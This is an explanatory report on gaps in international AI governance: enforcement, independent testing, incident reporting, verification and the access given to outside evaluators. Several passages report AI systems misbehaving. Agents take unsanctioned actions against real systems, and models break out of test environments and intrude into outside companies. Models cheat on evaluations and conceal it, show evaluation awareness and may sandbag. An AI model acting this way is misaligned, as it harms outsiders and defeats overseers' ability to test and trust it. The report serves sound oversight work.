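# Gaps in International AI Governance: Enforcement, Independent Testing, Incident Reporting and Verification

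## Who governs advanced AI, and the four tasks of oversight

International AI governance is the set of laws, pledges and institutions through which governments try to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence can do, including harm that crosses borders. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. Governments have written rules much faster than they have built the means to apply them. Applying them involves four tasks: testing models independently of the companies that build them, learning of incidents, enforcing rules, and verifying what developers in other countries do.

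### The models and their developers

The rules with the highest stakes concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use *compute* instead. Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California calls a model "frontier" only above 10²⁶, ten times as much. *Frontier AI Safety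 and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets no number and defines the frontier by capability alone. A compute threshold lets a company tell in advance whether a model will exceed it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so a regulator who wants to know what a model can do has to test it.

The abilities that worry regulators most are *dangerous capabilities*, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or acting outside human control. Schwab and colleagues give a reason for regulating the model itself as well as its uses: training sets the capability, every product built on the model inherits it, and no single product reveals it. Some of this has already surfaced during testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen events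 across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps with little human help.)

Very few companies work at this level, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China's include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that none had a domestic developer above California's threshold by 30 July 2026, based on outside estimates of training compute. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are close to the threshold but below it.

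Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, a regulator has one company to inspect and one service to shut down. Once the parameters are public, other people can retrain the model, build it into their own products and redistribute it, and the original developer cannot recall it.

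### Laws, pledges and forums

Only a few jurisdictions have binding law on frontier models. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives frontier developers duties concerning catastrophic risk and "critical safety incidents". China regulates AI by subject, and the World Internet Conference lists Chinese measures on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and, since May 2026, agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act and its enforcement decree set a compute threshold and require AI companies to assess and manage risk, but they create no channel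 for reporting serious incidents.

Voluntary pledges have a broader reach. At the Seoul summit in 2024, frontier developers signed joint commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions. An industry alliance in China organised a similar commitment among Chinese companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is far more detailed than either, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate, so it relies on companies choosing to submit their models for testing. Texts without legal force can still influence what companies do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

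The international forums discussed here can convene, study and recommend, but none has the power to inspect or fine a developer. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Government testing bodies from several countries run joint exercises through their own network. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report and the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization the same month, with 29 founding members and outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

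Schwab and colleagues read 101 legal and policy texts from their twenty jurisdictions and extracted 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

### How the four tasks depend on each other

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule that illustrates the dependence. Under this rule, developers must test future frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and if the risk looks unmanageable, they must address it before large-scale deployment.

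Someone has to run that test and decide how much help is too much. Without a measurement, nobody can tell whether a model complies. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues found, six are in binding law, and two of those impose testing requirements on the model's developer. Most provisions name a kind of test but not the score that would count as failing. Ninety of the 136 allow or prescribe self-assessment, so the regulator's main evidence is often the developer's own account.

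Suppose the model passes and the company releases it. Months later a user phrases a request in a way no tester tried, and the model gives help it was supposed to withhold. The regulator learns of this through incident reporting. A report shows that the safeguard failed and which test needs fixing, so testers can improve it for the next model. Reports of a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, provide the same information without the harm.

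Enforcement depends on both testing and incident reporting. A regulator that cannot test models and does not hear of incidents has nothing to act on, however large the fines it can impose. Testing and reporting also depend on enforcement, because a company that faces no penalty can refuse a test or withhold a report. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's institute can discover that a model is dangerous and publish the finding, but it has no power to make the developer change anything.

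All this works, at best, within one jurisdiction. If a rival country's developers skip the test, the country that enforces it burdens its own developers and still faces the risk. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others do the same. They saw signs of this in 2025, when both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind each other. If they are right, domestic enforcement is weak partly because countries cannot reliably check what others are doing.

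### Evaluation is not verification

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Verification* means checking that another party keeps a rule, using methods meant to work even if that party wants to cheat. For example, a model's score on a set of virology questions is an evaluation result. Verification is needed to establish that the score is genuine, that it came from the model the company actually runs, and that no second, untested model sits in another data centre.

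Baker and colleagues divide the job the same way. An inspector has to check the computing that a country declares, including whether the declared test results are real, and confirm that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing. Even a perfect evaluation helps only with the first task. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* why evaluations between rivals are difficult even there. The inspectors must be sure they are testing the right model, without the developer having to hand over its model or code and without the inspectors having to expose their own sensitive material. The test also has to work, which current evaluation methods often cannot guarantee.

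The word "verification" also has a milder, domestic meaning in this literature. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) uses it for the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes private bodies that would check one AI tool against fixed requirements, for one use. Their findings would not cover the developer or the model in general. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants might need the check, while another that uses the same model to draft emails might not. This is closer to a product inspection than to arms control, because the company has agreed to be inspected and nobody expects it to have secret facilities.

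The central problem between states is that they can hide what they are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear treaties, where satellites and other instruments produce physical measurements that trained experts can judge against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. AI chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence. They also expect that a determined state could get around chip-based verification methods until research advances substantially.

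### How prepared 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference published the widest recent survey of these tasks in November 2026. The Conference dates its founding as an international organisation to July 2022 (World Internet Conference, 2026). Its AI safety programme assessed 24 countries, among them the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil, on "governance readiness" for frontier AI. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer.

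The method applies fixed rules, which is a strength. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators across six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. Each indicator has five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, rather than a tier based on total points. Tiers S and A together count as "relatively stable arrangements".

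The indicators closest to the four tasks came out as follows, with standard-setting for comparison.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A takes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, a participating seat on the international standards committee, and one supporting arrangement, such as a certification scheme |
| Independent verification and compliance review | Over 40% | A required assessment or an official certification scheme, plus continuing supervision or published findings |
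| Red teaming, system-level evaluation and auditing | Under 40% | Published tests of whole systems or agents, plus either published red-team results or both official guidance and pre-release assessment |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Under 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or joint warnings |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and published records of incidents received or handled |
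| Deployment controls | About a fifth | Legal or official controls, a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and a case since 2024 in which an authority started to restrict one |

*Red teaming* is testing by people who look for weaknesses and opportunities for misuse. The last row is the assessment's closest measure of enforcement against a dangerous system, and it has the lowest share in the table, about five of 24 countries. Countries do much better on standards, which they can write without getting access to anyone's model or confronting a company.

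The scores describe arrangements visible in public documents and do not measure how well those arrangements work. Some indicators also require a record of action since January 2024, so a law alone does not earn a country tier A for incident reporting. But the scores do not account for the quality of that action, so an authority that handled a few incidents badly and never heard of a hundred others could qualify. A country can also reach tier A without covering near misses, even though they appear in the indicator's title.

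The figure for independent verification needs the most caution because it counts domestic certification, including voluntary schemes. A country could reach tier A with a voluntary certificate for AI products and one published result. None of the 22 indicators measures whether a country could check that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, so "over 40%" does not show progress towards verifying an international agreement.

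Some features of the method push scores down. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence, so a government that publishes little may look worse than it is. General cybersecurity rules do not count unless they mention AI, even if they would cover an AI incident. Giving France, Germany and Italy credit for the same EU law pushes scores up, which matters in a sample of 24.

Who did the scoring also matters. The writing group comes from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Conference, although one of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and China is one of the countries assessed. Another team could redo the work using the published tier rules, and the Conference draws up no overall ranking, but the writing group still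 chose what to count.

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is a useful check because a separate team produced it, through a research programme at Arcadia Impact, using different definitions. Thirteen countries appear in both samples. Their count is stricter in one respect, since it includes only provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, and it leaves out the United States and China. It finds the same gap in incident reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, and none outside the EU has a binding duty in force that applies to the company providing the model.

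## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could carry out a cyberattack on its own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results, but AISI got a different answer within weeks.

### From a threat to a release decision

A tester begins by specifying who would use the model and what they would use it to do, because a threat like "cyber capability" is too vague to test. AISI looked at an attacker who already has access to a company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to the model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model could have gained that access for the attacker.

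The tester then chooses tasks that represent the threat. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model must find a hidden string of characters (the flag) by exploiting weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. Each challenge tests a narrow skill. AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where the model must chain many steps together, as a real attacker would. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. Another range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

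These ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". The security company Irregular tries to get closer to real conditions with a test suite that uses real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

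A raw score means little without a human comparison. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. For AISI's narrower suite, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that testers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses these times to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task (in expert time) that a model completes with a given reliability. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

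The human baseline is weakest for the hardest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer be used to measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

Testers also have to obtain the model, ideally both without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see what an ordinary user could get out of it. If they have only the safeguarded version, they may mistake a refusal for an inability. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the developers' *classifiers*, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Few outside testers have the staff or access to do the same.

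I know of no equally clear published comparison in cyber, but a biology test shows why testers want both versions.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI gave the biosecurity group several variants of the model. Variants with full safeguards refused every request for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Testing only the public product would have missed this weakness, which matters because users sometimes get past classifiers. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

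The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. For agents, this depends largely on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) testers allow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

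Cyber tests are fairly mechanical to score, since the model either finds the flag or does not. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

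Someone must then decide what the score means for release. Most of the official provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected specify no failing score, so in practice developers often set their own thresholds. OpenAI concluded in its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It still released the model, with stronger safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the model refuse advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and planned to widen access in stages. When a developer relies on safeguards to justify release, the decision depends less on the capability score than on whether the safeguards hold, which must be tested separately.

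### What failed attempts can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a successful attempt shows that a model has an ability, so test results set a lower bound on what it can do. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, set too small a budget or been unlucky. Of these explanations, only bad luck has a probability that is easy to calculate.

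Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible at the 95 percent level, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts this gives about 0.058, so a tester who sees no successes cannot rule out a true success rate of 5.8 percent. Even a low rate matters because a malicious user can keep trying. At 5 percent per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.

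| Attempts by the tester, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Long agent tests commonly allow only five or ten attempts per task, because each attempt is expensive. If the model fails every time, a regulator still learns very little about whether a determined user could get it to succeed with many more attempts.

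A rare success is more useful if the user can recognise it. An attacker who gains control of a system knows that the attempt worked, but someone with a hundred contradictory answers to a scientific question may not know which is right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not.

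The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test conditions match the user's. If a model fails every time because it lacks one tool, a thousand more attempts without that tool won't show what the model could do with it. AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, a later saved version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

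A score of zero supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if testers made many attempts, can show they tried hard to elicit the ability, and report where the model failed. A model that fails at the first step every time is more reassuring than one that repeatedly fails just before finishing the task.

### How results mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the cap, meaning they gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at a cap of 100 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of the progress with each generation.

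More tokens do not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Testers can also have good reasons to use a small budget. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Readers can use a graph of score against budget to judge whether the budget held the score down. If the line is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score reflects the tester's budget more than the model's limit. A report that gives neither the budget nor the number of attempts is poor evidence that a model is safe.

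Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score. If a model saw a known software flaw and its solution during training, it may be remembering the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws that had become known in the previous three months. Irregular's separate results make it unlikely that memory explains all of Astra's improvement. Reports are more useful if they state when the testers wrote the questions, whether anyone had published them, and how much the score changes on fresh ones.

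Models can also find answers during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes attempted a prohibited shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution or probing the scoring software. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and their written reasoning often omitted it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. Readers should expect a report on agents to describe a similar review, because without one a success may not demonstrate the ability being tested.

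A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz comments that the older model was already highly aware of evaluations, including when it did not mention them. This does not show that either model changed its results, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

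Making tests more realistic helps but is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of its research history.

Careful evaluators report how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently in those cases. A lack of such mentions is only weak reassurance, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. An unexpected drop in a dangerous skill is another warning sign. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on some biology tests and worried about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though refusals or chance could produce the same pattern. It is even harder to detect when a developer has deliberately trained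 its model to hide an ability.

Finally, a result can go out of date. The second Mythos Preview checkpoint shows how much a model can change without getting a new name. A developer or user can also add tools, write better software for running the model as an agent, or train it further on selected data (*fine-tuning*). Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model after release. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive fine-tuning. A report should therefore identify the exact model version, the test date and the tools used. If the developer has since changed the model or tools, the old result is only a starting point. For an open-weight model, a reader should also check whether the testers tried fine-tuning it.

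These problems help explain a broader finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that current evaluation methods often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. Part of the difficulty is that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes.

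### When tests reach real systems

Good elicitation can make a test dangerous. To learn what a capable attacker could achieve, testers remove safeguards, give the model powerful tools and sometimes connect it to the internet. In 2026 several tests run this way affected outsiders.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, in what became known as the Hugging Face breach. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. The company later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their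 surroundings were real.

Anthropic's first search, an automated review of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Even a company with full access to its own records can therefore overlook a serious event at first. Anthropic also engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

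Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026). Google also confirmed intrusions, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026).

The AISI incident of July 2026 had a different cause, because the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough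 as capabilities grew. Its general security monitoring caught the activity, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only a vigilant outsider prevented it.

AISI now plans tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It announced the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The suspension reduces the danger to outsiders but may make the tests less realistic. If a Claude model scores lower on a cyber test after that date, the loss of internet access could explain the difference.

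## The staff, money and access that testing needs

Tests like these take specialists, computing power and a copy of the model, and many governments lack all three. At a panel reported in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom said that traditional regulation cannot keep up with AI partly because technical expertise is scarce outside the leading developers.

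### What a public tester costs

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

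Thorough testing can use up such sums quickly. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). To rule out a success rate above 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 attempts that all fail. If each attempt on a cyber range uses 100 million tokens, the test uses 30 billion. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, this one test of one model costs $150,000, before the wages of the people who build the range and read the transcripts.

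Better safeguards also make testing take more staff time. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel recorded by Digital Watch that AISI's testers took minutes at the beginning of 2025 to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. By February 2026, they took seven to ten hours for the latest models. The increase is good for safety, but it means an institute with the same staff can test fewer models.

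A well-funded testing body can still lack the right to test a model. AISI has access agreements with the major developers but cannot compel them to provide a model. The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which matters because using these powers takes skilled people.

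The American body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also cooperated with developers on testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys companies' safety practices, that it had worked with both the center and its British counterpart. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

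Open-weight models are an exception, because a tester can download them without asking. But the download contains only the finished model, so it leaves out much of what a regulator might want to know.

### What each kind of access can answer

The right level of access depends on the question. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| What the tester gets | Questions it can help answer | What the tester still cannot see |
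|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What can an ordinary user get out of the product? | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| A version without safeguards | What could someone do who got past the filters? | Why the model acted as it did |
| Raw reasoning records | Did the model consider cheating, or mention that it was in a test? | Reasoning that the model never wrote down |
| Parameters and training checkpoints | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? When did a bad habit first appear? | How the company uses and supervises the model |
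| Staff and internal documents | Do the company's monitors cover all internal use? Does its public account match what it knows? | What staff do not know or will not discuss |

Outside testers used to work mostly with the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do serious damage during internal use, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, as on the model. Apollo, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, adds that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded work itself, but the argument doesn't depend on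 trusting Apollo, since a test of the finished model cannot show what an earlier version did on the company's network.

Some companies have already given testers more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. These records are useful but incomplete, because models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning, as AISI found.

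Access to internal documents can change an assessment even without new tests. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

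The difference matters because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Testers limited to a public interface would not have raised this question, however much testing they did.

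An earlier review shows that an evaluator can accept a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public material from previous work, including a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another report.

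### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. The companies have since carried out these pledges quite differently.

Anthropic began giving independent evaluators employee-level access with METR, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these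 assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic had a broader right to redact this report, covering any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check its reasoning.

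OpenAI signed up four organisations, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each has a separate job:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
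- METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs.) A second, which the two have agreed in outline, would test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception.
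- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from oversight, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

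Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. She argues that this matters because employees can point out questions that an outsider has failed to ask. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

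OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

### How independent they are

Five questions help in judging an evaluator's independence. The table applies them to AISI and to two of the private arrangements.

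| Question | AISI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The British government | Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who sets the scope? | AISI, within the access a company agrees to give | METR, with tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Both agreed the subject; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
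| Who may publish? | AISI | METR; Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Who can end it? | A company can stop providing models | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Who sees unreleased models? | AISI, before release | METR has assessed internal models | Transluce sees at least one but cannot publish results on it |

The private arrangements handle payment fairly well. Transluce refuses a fee, which removes an obvious conflict of interest but means that somebody else must fund the work. Hiroki Hibuka, a law professor at Kyoto University, told the Digital Watch panel that executives are unlikely to seek independent audits without a clear economic benefit. Mansbach suggested that clearer liability, insurance and a marketable seal of approval could provide that benefit. The developer would then probably be the evaluator's customer,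 which would bring back the conflict of interest.

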